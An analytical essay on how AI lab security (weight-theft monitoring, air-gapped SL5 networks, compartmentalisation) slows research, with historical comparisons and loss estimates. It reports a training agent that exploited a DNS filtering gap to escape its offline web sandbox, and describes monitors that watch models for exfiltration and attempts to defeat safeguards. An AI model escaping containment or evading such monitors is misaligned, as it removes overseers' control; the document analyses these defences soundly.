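A lab can let work proceed and intervene when something looks wrong, instead of requiring approval in advance. Researchers then lose time only when the monitoring system raises an alarm, but some alarms will be false. Anthropic says its security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests somebody is taking the weights. A researcher with an unusual but legitimate task can produce the same pattern.

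For example, suppose a researcher copies 200 gigabytes of recorded activations to another machine for analysis. This is more data than has ever left the account, so the monitoring software cuts the connection and locks the workspace. The researcher spends 20 minutes finding out that the security system, not a bug in the script, stopped the transfer. A security analyst gets to the report three hours later and takes half an hour to compare the logs with the researcher's explanation and unlock the workspace. Restarting the transfer and reloading the experiment takes another 40 minutes. The false alarm delays the work by four and a half hours, three of them spent waiting for the analyst.

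Researchers would lose little time on average to such lockouts if they were rare. In a lab with 300 researchers who each work 250 eight-hour days a year, one false alarm per 1,000 working days means 75 lockouts and about 340 lost hours, less than 0.1% of the total. Even if all 75 fell on the same 15 people, perhaps those who study activations and so move the most data, each would lose only about 1% of the year. The loss is much larger when an alarm stops a large job instead of one person's workspace. If 1,000 GPUs stand idle for four and a half hours, the lab loses 4,500 GPU-hours.

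False alarms also make the monitoring less useful. If a real theft attempt happens once in ten years, the analysts in this example see 750 false alarms for every real attempt, and they may get into the habit of unlocking workspaces without a proper check. Fewer false alarms would therefore help both the researchers and the security team.

### Monitoring that watches the models

The best-known published figure for the cost of monitoring concerns software that monitors AI models rather than staff. It comes from *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI's statement of 18 August 2026 on its safeguards for training and testing. The software looks for models that gain unauthorised access, steal data, do damage or try to defeat safeguards. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated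 investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and tool use.

The system is designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of finding a concern. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams all get an urgent call. They are supposed to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A false alarm therefore interrupts three teams, and it also stops legitimate research if they can't clear it in time.

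OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a page of product documentation, warns that a system for monitoring its customers' agents can flag legitimate activity and that a flag doesn't prove a violation. OpenAI doesn't say how often the system flags legitimate activity.

Investigating before locking a workspace disrupts researchers less than locking it at once, but it would give a thief more time. In 30 minutes, a connection of one gigabit per second can carry 225 gigabytes, more than a tenth of a two-terabyte model, and RAND advises labs to assume that a tenth may be enough. A lab that wants to investigate first therefore needs tight limits on outbound bandwidth. Those limits make it harder to export results, but they let the security team check a suspicious job without stopping it.

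OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses compute equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", though this varies widely between workloads. The monitoring covers all RL training and evaluations in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and all other use of Astra with tools. OpenAI had previously concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest.

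The effect on a lab's total output depends on how much of its computing power goes to monitored inference. If all of it went to monitored inference, a lab with a fixed number of chips could do about 17% less work, because each unit of work would need 1.2 times as much computing. The lab could do about 9% less if the share were half, and about 2% less if it were a tenth. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the share. It may be substantial, because much of the computing in RL training is inference, which produces the attempts used to adjust the model's weights.

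The 20% covers only computing power, not the time of the people who answer alerts or the engineering work needed to move research onto the monitored systems. OpenAI gives no figure for these, but says that meeting its new security standards for research environments brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

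## Isolated networks and secure rooms

An isolated network protects the weights by removing the connections through which they could leave. Nevo's guarded room isolates a handful of experiments, while the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues would isolate a whole research organisation. Staff would develop, train and use the lab's models on one air-gapped network, which could span several buildings joined by encrypted links. The weight enclaves would be smaller isolated areas inside that network.

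Putting researchers' desks inside the air-gapped network makes results easier to use. A chart only has to move from an enclave to the surrounding network, where the researcher can read it, not to the internet. But the bandwidth limit at the edge of the enclave still applies, and almost everything else the researcher needs is now outside the air gap.

### A working day inside

Suppose the researcher who is trying to make a model less agreeable works under the draft standard. The researcher enters through two interlocking doors, which stop anyone from slipping in behind an authorised person. Phones stay outside because the standard bans wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video conferencing. The room has no windows unless safety rules require them. Two authorised people must be present at all times, so the researcher cannot stay late alone. Anyone without the highest of five internal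 clearance levels also needs a constant escort who has it. The researcher cannot work from home because every computer on the network has to be in a room like this, but the lab can build secure offices in other cities.

Researchers can write code and try it on a small model much as before, but it is harder to bring in anything from outside, such as a software package or a set of example conversations. All external data first goes to a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Automated detectors there scan for material meant to compromise AI systems, including poisoned training examples, malicious code and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Anything they flag goes into quarantine, where a person may review it.

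False alarms add up quickly, because software packages usually depend on other packages. If a researcher needs 40 packages and the detectors wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones, there is a 33% chance that at least one is held up. If they wrongly flag 5%, the chance is 87%.

Datasets have the same problem on a larger scale. With ten million documents and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the detectors would wrongly flag 10,000 documents, which would take about 167 hours to check at a minute each. The standard lets a lab review just a sample, so it could leave the rest in quarantine and train without them. This hardly matters if the documents are interchangeable, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to test a model against known jailbreaks, since that dataset consists entirely of material the detectors are designed to flag.

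Thiergart and colleagues concede that even the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers, and they call for more research on it. For now, screening would make researchers wait, and a capable state could probably still get past it.

Most results can stay on the network. RAND's SL5 limit of 50 gigabytes a month is ample for those that have to leave it, such as a paper for publication, so the researcher would mostly be waiting for someone to approve the transfer.

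Researchers would probably miss web search most often. To look up an error message, they have to leave the room, use another computer and come back with the answer written down or memorized. If 20 searches a day take five minutes each instead of one, a researcher loses 80 minutes, a sixth of an eight-hour day. The lab can avoid much of this loss by keeping copies of technical documentation and published papers on the isolated network, although the copies will lack the newest material.

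Software updates slow down too. A programmer who normally installs a bug fix within minutes has to wait for the next transfer from outside. If transfers happen once a week, the average wait is three and a half days, plus the time for screening.

### Replacing outside software

Screening is the milder way to deal with outside software. For SL5, RAND's 2024 study also lists strong limits on who may supply it, such as allowing only the lab itself or an extremely reliable source. AI researchers use many open-source packages, some maintained by a single volunteer. An attacker who takes over such a volunteer's account could add malicious code to the package, which would then reach every lab that installs it.

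Writing internal replacements takes engineers away from other work, and so does maintaining them. If a lab replaced 100 packages and each took a fifth of an engineer's time to maintain, it would need 20 engineers for upkeep alone. Researchers would also lose the improvements that outsiders make for free, and new staff would have to learn tools that nobody else uses.

The replacements may also be less secure in some ways. People find flaws in software largely by using it. Suppose one user in 10,000 runs into a certain bug each year. A public package with a million users would produce about 100 reports of it a year, but an internal package with 1,000 users would produce one report a decade. Specialists search for security flaws deliberately, but they also tend to study popular software. An attacker who got hold of the internal code could therefore find flaws that everyone else had missed. Hiring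 more engineers to write the replacements would also increase the number of insiders who could plant a flaw, a risk that code review reduces but does not remove.

The air gap makes replacing every public package less necessary, because a malicious package on an isolated network can't easily send the weights out. It could still corrupt results or sabotage a training run. A lab could reasonably write its own replacements only for the weight enclaves, where the draft standard already keeps software to a minimum, and use screened copies of public packages everywhere else. AI coding agents would make the replacements easier to write and check, but wouldn't give them more users.

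### Six years behind an air gap

Yonatan Cale, who spent about six years as a developer on an air-gapped network in the Israeli military, says working this way is annoying but "doable". Cale wants AI labs to do their engineering on such networks to protect both their weights and their methods from states. Cale also thinks a lab like Anthropic could build a more convenient secure environment than any the US government offers, or at least do some parts of it very well.

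This is good evidence that people can write software for years without an internet connection, but weak evidence about how much more they would have written with one. A military unit can also impose conditions that researchers at an AI lab might not accept, since they can easily get a job at a rival.

Cale's more useful point is that moving to an isolated network causes many small problems, which a lab can solve one at a time if it starts early. For example, a lab that isn't yet in a hurry can allow working from home for the moment, ask employees whether a secure office nearer home would suit them, and work out how to protect the link between the offices. If the lab waits until it urgently needs the security, its security staff will be too busy to experiment and will ban working from home.

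Cale's experience may be a poor guide to AI labs, however, because AI tools have changed how people write software. A developer cut off from these tools now has more to lose than one on a military network did a few years ago, and the loss grows as the tools become more useful. At OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays to each human workday, an air gap that took all the agents away would cut research output by 24% if an agent's day is worth a tenth of a person's, and by 61% if it is worth half.

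But a frontier lab can run its own models on the isolated network, and the draft standard assumes that it will. The standard's main use case is a lab close to fully automating AI research, whose models write and run experiments inside the air gap. Other organisations are also interested in running AI this way. *Securing Intelligence*, a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026), calls air-gapped AI systems a strategic necessity.

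A lab's own models would not replace every outside tool. Anthropic's staff could use Claude inside the network, but they couldn't use Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, unless Anthropic signed a deal with its maker to install it there. Each such product would need its own deal, along with servers and staff to support it. Agents that normally read websites while they work would have to use stored copies instead.

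A frontier lab seems able to avoid the worst of the productivity loss from an air gap. If most of the value of AI tools comes from the model, a lab that makes one of the best models can keep most of that value by running its own model inside the isolated network. A small company that rents its AI tools would be in a much worse position.

### An option to switch on later

The SL5 Task Force, the group behind the draft standard, does not expect labs to work like this yet. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the group's mission as giving US labs the option of SL5 and enabling them to activate it within three to six months of deciding to. The March 2026 draft allows six months, with a target of having the option ready by 2028 or 2029. It therefore concentrates on preparations that take years, such as secure buildings, chips with new protective features and a programme for vetting staff.

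The Task Force wants labs to reach SL5 without giving up productivity or national competitiveness, partly so that labs will adopt the standard. Adoption is voluntary, and a lab that accepted a large slowdown on its own would fall behind its rivals. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, which Thiergart and colleagues say takes account of competitive pressure and the need to keep innovating quickly. They ask labs to send evidence and ideas that could change the requirements, but they do not estimate how much the current requirements would slow research.

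One proposal for reducing the loss is to divide the work between models. The strongest model would stay in an enclave and send out only a plan for an experiment, which weaker models in the wider network would carry out. The plan might be a few pages long, so it would use very little bandwidth. This should work well for experiments on small models. It wouldn't help much with research on the strongest model itself, because those experiments have to run in the enclave.

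Switching on SL5 within six months also conflicts with Cale's advice. A lab could have the buildings and chips ready years in advance while its researchers went on working as before. When the new rules took effect, everyone would discover at once which tools were missing and which approvals took too long, probably at a time when delays would do the most harm. Moving one team early would reveal many of these problems with much less disruption.

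Large training runs may be the hardest work to fit into the design. Each enclave has to be in a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Anything too large for an enclave's outbound limit has to be carried on encrypted physical media. When a lab trains one model in several data centres, the sites have to keep exchanging weight updates, which can be as large as the weights themselves. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, that the sites could do this once a day. If a training step takes 30 seconds, each site would complete 2,880 steps between exchanges, and the copies of the model could diverge. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training across several sites may prove infeasible under this rule. In that case, a lab could use only the chips in one facility for its largest run.

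They also leave open whether chips with the necessary protections will be available in time and whether the proposed checks on sequences of operations can work for training and interpretability research.

### Serving a finished model

A model that no longer changes is much easier to isolate. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 out of reach, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that labs could achieve it today with proven technology by building facilities that only run trained models.

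The facility would divide its systems into strictly separate parts and connect them through data diodes, hardware that lets data pass in only one direction. Engineers would strip components down to the few functions they need and use formal methods (mathematical proofs that a design meets its specification) to check the most critical ones. This design suits a service that takes in questions and sends out answers, because both are small compared with the weights and the software that handles them can stay the same for months.

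RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. It recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Fixed software is the biggest obstacle for researchers, who change their code many times a day. Changing a component that has a proof could require a new one. Researchers also need to bring in new datasets and take out logs and recordings, which are far larger than ordinary answers.

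Researchers could still use such a facility for work that only needs queries. The researcher with the overly agreeable model, for example, could send it the few thousand baseline questions. But the fine-tuning run that follows would have to happen somewhere else, where there would be another copy of the same weights. A thief would presumably attack the less protected copy. A secure inference centre therefore fully protects a model only when the lab has finished changing it and has removed or equally protected every other copy.

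### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI learned how much calendar time isolation can take when a lab adds it to research already under way. Its main concern was containment, or preventing a model in training from reaching outside systems. Protecting weights from theft is a different aim, but both involve cutting research computers off from the internet.

The first delays followed an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI paused all frontier-model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold,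 and many training and evaluation jobs for Astra were waiting to move to more secure environments.

The new barriers failed a month later, on 20 September, as the news agency IANS describes in *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). An agent was training on search tasks, and the system was supposed to send all its web traffic to an offline copy of the web. The agent found a gap in the filtering of DNS, which translates website names into network addresses, and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all use of them with tools, until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system for further weaknesses. The pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November.

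Eleven days is 3% of a year, and adding the two weeks in the summer brings the total to about 7%. This is only a rough guide to the research lost, because the pauses covered different work. Researchers could use weaker models in the meantime, but some jobs stayed on hold for longer than either pause. The September pause also took the most capable models away from any staff who used them as coding agents, so it could have slowed projects unrelated to training those models.

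OpenAI has not published how many experiments or working days it lost. Its only statement about the effect on research, an August acknowledgment of "great cost and delays", came before the second pause. The company may not regret all of the lost time. Less than two weeks before the September incident, its chief scientist expressed hope that the industry would slow down, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

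Much of the delay came from the transition. OpenAI had to inspect and move jobs that were already running and repair the gaps it found. It would not have to repeat most of this work for every new experiment, which fits Cale's argument for starting early. But the September incident also shows that a lab can wrongly believe it has isolated a system, and further gaps could cause more pauses.

OpenAI's frontier models no longer have live internet access during training, a lasting change that Campbell (2026) reported on 23 October in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. By November, OpenAI also had its strongest models continually testing the containment and had a central system that could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

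The rule probably hinders some research very little. The agent that escaped in September was already meant to be using a stored copy of the web, so the rule doesn't change that experiment's design. A stored copy also lets researchers compare results more fairly, because every training attempt uses the same pages. The loss is greater for tasks that depend on live services, such as making a booking or following the news. Researchers have to build imitations of these services, and a model may learn behavior from an imitation that doesn't work on the real service.

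OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If this delayed each eight-week run by a week, a team would complete 11% fewer runs in the same time. Teams could avoid most of that delay by writing the documentation during the previous run, unless the safety argument depended on that run's results.

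## Restricting what staff may know and discuss

An isolated network can stop files from leaving, but researchers still take home what they learn. Labs that guard their weights therefore tend to limit what staff know as well, usually through compartmentalisation, which means giving people only the information their own task requires. Compartmentalisation slows researchers down even when they have all the access to the weights they need, because they learn less from one another.

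### Why protecting weights leads to limits on information

Labs limit what staff may know and discuss mainly because weights are worth less to a lab if a rival knows how to train an equally good model. Some information would also help a thief reach the weights, such as where the lab keeps copies and who can approve access. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's July study of how to protect training methods, cites an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is roughly a threefold gain each year from the same chips. A stolen method can also improve every later model the thief trains, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it.

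The output limits that protect weights do little to protect methods. A method that fits in 500 characters of code is about 4,000 bits, which would pass through Nevo's channel of 100 bits per second in 40 seconds. Someone could also read it off a screen or mention it at a party. The lab therefore has to limit who learns the method.

A lab that wants to protect its methods must also protect its weights, because the weights can reveal some of those methods. But a lab can protect its weights without protecting its methods as strongly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a lab that guards its weights at the fourth of RAND's five levels and its methods only at the second, because it expects thieves to go for the weights. Such a lab would do little to separate its researchers into compartments, since strict compartments are needed mainly to protect methods.

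### What researchers lose

If a lab splits 300 researchers into ten equal compartments, about 90% of the possible pairs of colleagues can no longer discuss their work freely. Most of those pairs would have had little to tell each other, but nobody can know in advance which conversations would be useful.

Some of the loss is duplicated work. If four teams each spend two weeks on the same dead end, the lab has wasted six of the eight weeks. Sharing what failed would prevent this, but that information is also valuable to a rival, so a cautious lab has a reason to restrict it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treated knowing what does not work as part of an algorithmic insight when they analysed their discussions with experts.

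Mistakes also survive longer when fewer people see the work. If each reader independently has a 20% chance of noticing a flaw, ten readers will catch it 89% of the time and three readers 49%. Before the Second World War, physicists found secrecy alien partly for this reason. They thought that interfering with open criticism would distort science as well as slow it (Physics Today, 1976).

New staff take longer to become useful because they can't browse old experiments and have to find out which permissions they need. If this delays each researcher by a month and the average researcher stays three years, the lab loses about 3% of its researchers' time. The effect on morale is harder to estimate. Researchers who can't discuss their work may enjoy it less and leave, taking what they know with them, so strict rules could cause some leaks.

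Compartments restrict AI agents too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access to a company's code may reveal restricted information to staff who lack permission to see it. A lab can prevent this by giving each compartment its own assistant, but then no assistant can tell a researcher that another team ran the same experiment last month. The lab might instead let one assistant see everything but report only that an overlap exists and whom to contact. It would have to be confident that users couldn't trick the assistant into revealing more.

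### OpenAI's "information tenting"

The best-known case at an AI lab is OpenAI's, which the *Financial Times* reported in July 2025, citing unnamed people close to the company. OpenAI began tightening its security in the summer of 2024, soon after Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee, had called on labs to silo their secrets. It sped up this effort in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of building the model with OpenAI's technology.

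OpenAI called its form of compartmentalisation "information tenting". It developed o1, a model trained to reason through a problem before answering, under the codename Strawberry. McKay reports in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* that only employees cleared for the project could discuss it in communal office spaces. Someone with a question about o1 therefore had to check who else was cleared before asking. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), the tents separated code and data as well as conversations.

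OpenAI also kept its internal systems offline unless someone approved a connection. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* describes this deny-by-default rule as a way to protect model weights. The company kept its most sensitive technology on computers that never connected to the internet, required staff to scan their fingerprints to enter some areas, and vetted staff more closely. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it was investing heavily in security to lead the industry, and City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that the company denied that it was responding to any specific breach.

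The tents made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development, according to SiliconANGLE's summary. "It got very tight – you either had everything or nothing," one person told the *Financial Times*. The same person said OpenAI had since begun telling more people what they needed to know without telling them everything else.

This change may have improved both research and security. Suppose a project has 20 secrets and 100 people outside it each need to know one. Under an all-or-nothing rule, the lab can refuse them all and slow their work, or admit them all and let 100 more people learn all 20 secrets. If it shares only what each person needs, they can all do their work and each learns only one secret, but somebody has to decide what each of the 100 needs to know.

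The newspaper's account doesn't include any measured effect on OpenAI's output. Several outlets repeated it, but they all relied on the same article, so their reports aren't independent confirmation. Employees who found the rules frustrating may also have been more willing to talk to a journalist. OpenAI did finish o1 inside a tent, but nobody knows how long the work would have taken without the restrictions. Even a measured slowdown would be hard to attribute to tenting, since OpenAI introduced network restrictions and other measures around the same time.

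The benefit is uncertain too. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. A company can do this through an ordinary customer account, so tents and fingerprint scanners would not prevent it. Wilkins suggests in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* that the restrictions may also have been a response to Meta hiring away OpenAI's researchers, reportedly with offers as high as nine figures. Tents would do more against this threat, because a researcher who has worked in one tent can take only that tent's secrets to a new employer.

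Tenting may also have protected the central idea of o1 for only a short time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use reasoning models as an example of an insight that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. Details of the training method would stay hidden for longer. A lab could hinder its researchers less by lifting internal restrictions on the general idea once it releases the product and keeping them only on the details.

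### The delay Szilard blamed on compartmentalisation

The atomic bomb project of the Second World War is the usual historical comparison. General Leslie Groves, who took it over in September 1942, wanted each worker to know only what the job required. The Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard* describes the rule as a ban on discussing anything beyond one's own limited responsibilities. Szilard, a physicist who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, was among the rule's most outspoken opponents.

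Szilard supported keeping the work secret from outsiders but wanted the scientists inside the project to talk freely. In 1939 he had urged the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie to delay publishing results that might help Germany.

*Proposed Conversation with Bush* (Szilard, 1944) gives a striking example of the harm. Szilard wrote the memo for a talk with Vannevar Bush, who had directed the research before the Army took over. At Columbia University, Szilard and Enrico Fermi were studying how uranium atoms split, while Harold Urey was working on how to separate the rare type of uranium that splits most easily. From autumn 1940, the authorities banned free exchange between such groups. Szilard and Fermi had made the relevant measurements but didn't realise that separated uranium could make a lightweight bomb. British physicists, who could discuss both subjects with each other, worked this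 out and told the US government in mid-1941.

In December 1945 Szilard told a Senate committee that compartmentalisation had delayed the bomb by 18 months and that, "according to my best guess", it could otherwise have been ready by about the spring of 1944. Leviero's *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea* reports that, according to the same testimony, security rules stopped American scientists from discussing plutonium production with their Canadian colleagues, who then developed a better process than the American one. The committee's chairman had the transcript sent to General Groves in case he wished to reply.

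Szilard's example is good evidence that compartments can hide an important idea from people who already have the facts they need to find it. It is much weaker evidence that compartments caused a delay of 18 months. The ban began almost two years before Groves took charge, and the British supplied the missing idea within a year, so something else would have to explain the rest of the delay.

Some of the other delays in the memo have a different cause. In 1942, for instance, the Army chose the engineering firm Stone and Webster to help build the plutonium plants. Szilard recalls that scientists at the Chicago laboratory almost unanimously thought this a mistake and said so freely, but officials took four months to admit it. Although the scientists had the information and could discuss it, they had no way to make officials listen. Szilard still thought the limits on discussion contributed, because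 they prevented scientists from putting joint recommendations on record.

In *Big Science*, the historian Stanley Goldberg (1995) gives several other reasons for the slow start. Some of Bush's advisers doubted that a bomb was feasible in time for the war. The expert committees that reported in May and July 1941 paid too little attention to engineering. Scientists were trying six or seven ways of separating uranium, and none had produced definitive results by that summer. Understanding earlier that a light bomb was possible might have brought in money sooner, but it would not have solved the separation problem.

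Production remained a bottleneck until the end of the war. The Hiroshima bomb used all the uranium the project had separated by August 1945, and the project would not have had enough for another before January 1946. A uranium bomb in early 1944 would have required much faster factories as well as an earlier idea. Szilard believed that scientists who knew more would probably have invented better separation methods, but conceded that nobody could say which ones.

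The historian Goldberg thinks much more highly of Groves than Szilard did. *Who Was the Man Behind the Manhattan Project?* (Isenstein, 1995) summarises Goldberg's view that Groves divided an enormous job into manageable pieces and reassembled them, which allowed the United States to build the bomb in under three years. Groves and Szilard were hardly neutral about each other. In *General Leslie Groves's Interview* (Voices of the Manhattan Project), Groves recalls a senior colleague's warning that Szilard wanted the scientists to run the project. Groves also drafted a letter proposing to have Szilard interned.

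Szilard and Goldberg could both be right about different parts of the workforce. The project employed over 160,000 people at its peak, and most of them could build or run a factory without knowing what it was for. A small number of scientists needed to combine ideas from several fields, and compartments could harm their work badly while hardly affecting the average worker. Researchers at an AI lab are more like those scientists than the factory staff.

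Groves allowed an exception at Los Alamos, the remote New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, held a weekly colloquium where scientists from different divisions could discuss the whole problem. The boundary around the site was strict, but scientists had much more freedom inside it. When the laboratory found in the summer of 1944 that its planned design would not work with plutonium, it reorganised within two weeks to concentrate on a different design. Goldberg credits this to Groves's determination to finish quickly, but it probably helped that many of the scientists already understood the problem.

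This openness had a serious drawback. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb. An AI lab that copied the arrangement would let its researchers talk more freely, but one spy among them could learn most of its secrets.

### RAND's five levels for protecting methods

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues offer five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), which correspond to the same attacker classes as SL1 to SL5. They illustrate the levels with a fictional researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data and wants to know how another team's new training recipe depends on the data mix. With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read.

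| Level | How Dr. Chen gets the answer | Expected burden |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Reads the full recipe in the other team's repository | Minimal |
| ISL2 | Asks a manager, who gets a summary from the other team's leader | Minimal |
| ISL3 | Receives a summary without the recipe's techniques, after the compartment's owner agrees; software logs the transfer | Noticeable limits on flexibility |
| ISL4 | Needs approval from two people; the summary carries a hidden marker, and export limits apply to any document based on it | Likely to reshape how the lab works |
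| ISL5 | Sends a request through administrators without knowing who works on the recipe; staff hand over the answer on a storage device | Severe limits on daily work |

The burden ratings apply to each level as a whole, and RAND does not say how long the requests take. If each request took a day at ISL3, a question with two follow-ups would take three days, whereas Dr. Chen could have found the answers in an afternoon by reading the recipe. Someone on the other team also has to stop their own work to write each summary.

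Worse, summaries cover only what people ask about. If the recipe contained a trick that would also improve Dr. Chen's own work, the summary would probably leave it out. The Columbia physicists had the same difficulty, since neither group knew what to ask the other. Regular meetings between people cleared for both compartments would help, but under ISL5 nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments at a time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that this is particularly hard in AI research, where people often need to combine insights from several areas.

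The higher levels also restrict much of life outside the laboratory. At ISL4, staff need approval for international travel, must report relationships that could expose them to pressure, and can work remotely only from approved fixed locations. The lab may also plant slightly altered training recipes to trace leaks, and a researcher who mistakes one for the real recipe could waste an experiment. ISL5 bans remote work on protected methods and may require staff to live on site.

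Thiergart predicted in May 2025 that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of US government programmes would bring "prohibitive productivity costs". RAND concludes that labs can take practical steps to substantially reduce the risk, but this mostly concerns lower levels of security than Thiergart's prediction does. RAND expects little burden from ISL1 and ISL2, and thinks ISL3 is within the range of what security-conscious companies in defence and other regulated industries already do. Government-style rules come in mainly at ISL4 and ISL5, where RAND also expects major sacrifices. At these levels, it thinks protecting methods is likely to hurt productivity more than protecting weights, which a lab can keep in one place.

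Thiergart adds that government rules may not suit AI labs, because many of their technical staff are not US citizens and official clearances take too long. ISL5 would limit some methods to people cleared by a single country, so a lab could lose access to some of its own experts and slow down the rest.

Neither Thiergart nor RAND measured the loss. RAND consulted 20 experts, mostly in security, and its breakdown of their expertise lists only one in AI research. Such experts can judge well how a spy would get at a secret, but they are less able to estimate how much research depends on chance conversations, so the burden at ISL3 is especially uncertain. A defence contractor may manage well with formal compartments because its engineers work to a fixed specification, while AI researchers often change direction after each result.

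As in RAND's 2024 study, the experts disagreed about measures that would harm productivity. They disagreed more about whether the protection was worth the lost productivity than about the facts. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would reduce productivity.

A lab could try to limit productivity losses by restricting knowledge of only its few most valuable methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because some of the most important ideas are short and easy to pass on, and a lab may not recognise them all at first. They also note that some methods give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. A lab could therefore give each restriction an end date, so that researchers regain access to a method once rivals have probably found it.

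## How large the loss is and which research bears it

No frontier lab has published a controlled measurement of how much restricting access to weights slowed its researchers. Most published figures are either hypothetical numbers chosen to make an argument or measurements of computers rather than people. A short formula can turn guesses about a researcher's working week into a rough estimate of the loss, and studies of office security suggest what that estimate leaves out.

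### The published figures

The two best-known figures for the loss are hypothetical. In Situational Awareness (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner imagines security measures that slow a lab by 10%, and argues that the United States would do better with "90%-speed" progress than with no lead. He doesn't derive the 10% from anything. Brundage imagines a measure that slows a company's research or product development by 50%, which the company could not accept while its rivals are only months behind. According to Brundage, most single measures slow work much less than that, but introducing all of them at once would be quite disruptive.

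*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario of rapid AI progress, predicts that by December 2027 sabotage by the other side will be slowing the leading Chinese project by 40% and the leading American one by 5%. These percentages are easy to misread because they don't measure the effect of a lab's own precautions. They are also rough, since a footnote gives an example in which China slows the American project by 10% in August 2027, while the forecast's own data put that figure at 3%.

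Dean also expects the American lab to cut the number of employees who know its most important recent methods from 2,000 in December 2026 to 100 a year later. In the scenario, AI takes over most of the research in the same months, so the forecast is not evidence of how the cut would affect a lab that still relied on people. In one of the polls of security professionals that Dean drew on, 15 of 27 respondents doubted that even a government programme with over $100 billion could bring a frontier lab to SL5 within six months. The polls did not cover how much SL5 would slow research.

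OpenAI's 2026 restrictions came closest to producing real data on the loss. OpenAI said in August that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", and it published the drop in computing power for its restricted models. It didn't publish the effect on its researchers' output, which would have been hard to isolate. In September, Fortune (2026) reported both the new restrictions and OpenAI's account of how AI was speeding up its research. If AI tools made researchers faster that summer, the gain may have hidden a loss from the restrictions. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* suggests that containing models at that threshold may now require slower training cycles, but that is a journalist's inference.

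| Figure | Source | What it describes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% slower | Situational Awareness | A lab with stricter security | Illustration |
| 50% slower | Brundage | A measure too costly for one company | Illustration |
| 5% and 40% slower | Dean | Sabotage by a rival country | Forecast of a different effect |
| 18 months' delay | Szilard | Compartmentalisation in the atomic bomb project | Participant's guess |
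| About 20% extra inference computing | OpenAI | Monitoring of AI models | Company estimate |
| 59.2% fewer GPUs for restricted models, about 2% fewer in total | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning in the week after a restriction | Measurement of chips |
| From about 1% less output to three times slower | Three benchmark studies | Confidential computing | Measurement of chips |

Thiergart and AI Lab Watch also expect strict security to slow research, but neither gives a number. AI Lab Watch says its view is based on impressions from conversations with security specialists.

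### A formula for the loss

If a share f of a researcher's work takes k times as long under the new rules, work that used to take one hour now takes (1 − f) + fk hours. Output per hour falls accordingly:

loss = 1 − 1/((1 − f) + fk)

If restrictions double the time needed for a fifth of a researcher's work, productivity falls by about 17%. If that fifth takes only one and a half times as long, productivity falls by about 9%. The same arithmetic underlies Amdahl's law in computer science, which gives the speed-up of a program when only part of it runs faster.

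| Share of work affected | 1.5 times as long | Twice as long | 5 times as long | 10 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 5% | 17% | 31% |
| 20% | 9% | 17% | 44% | 64% |
| 50% | 20% | 33% | 67% | 82% |

For someone who spends a fifth of the week on restricted work, the formula gives the hypothetical 10% loss if that work takes about 1.6 times as long, which is easy to imagine, and the 50% loss if it takes six times as long. If the share is only 5%, the work would have to take 21 times as long to cause a 50% loss. Rules about access to weights are therefore unlikely to halve the output of most researchers, but they could do so for someone who spends half the week on the weights and now needs three times as long for that work.

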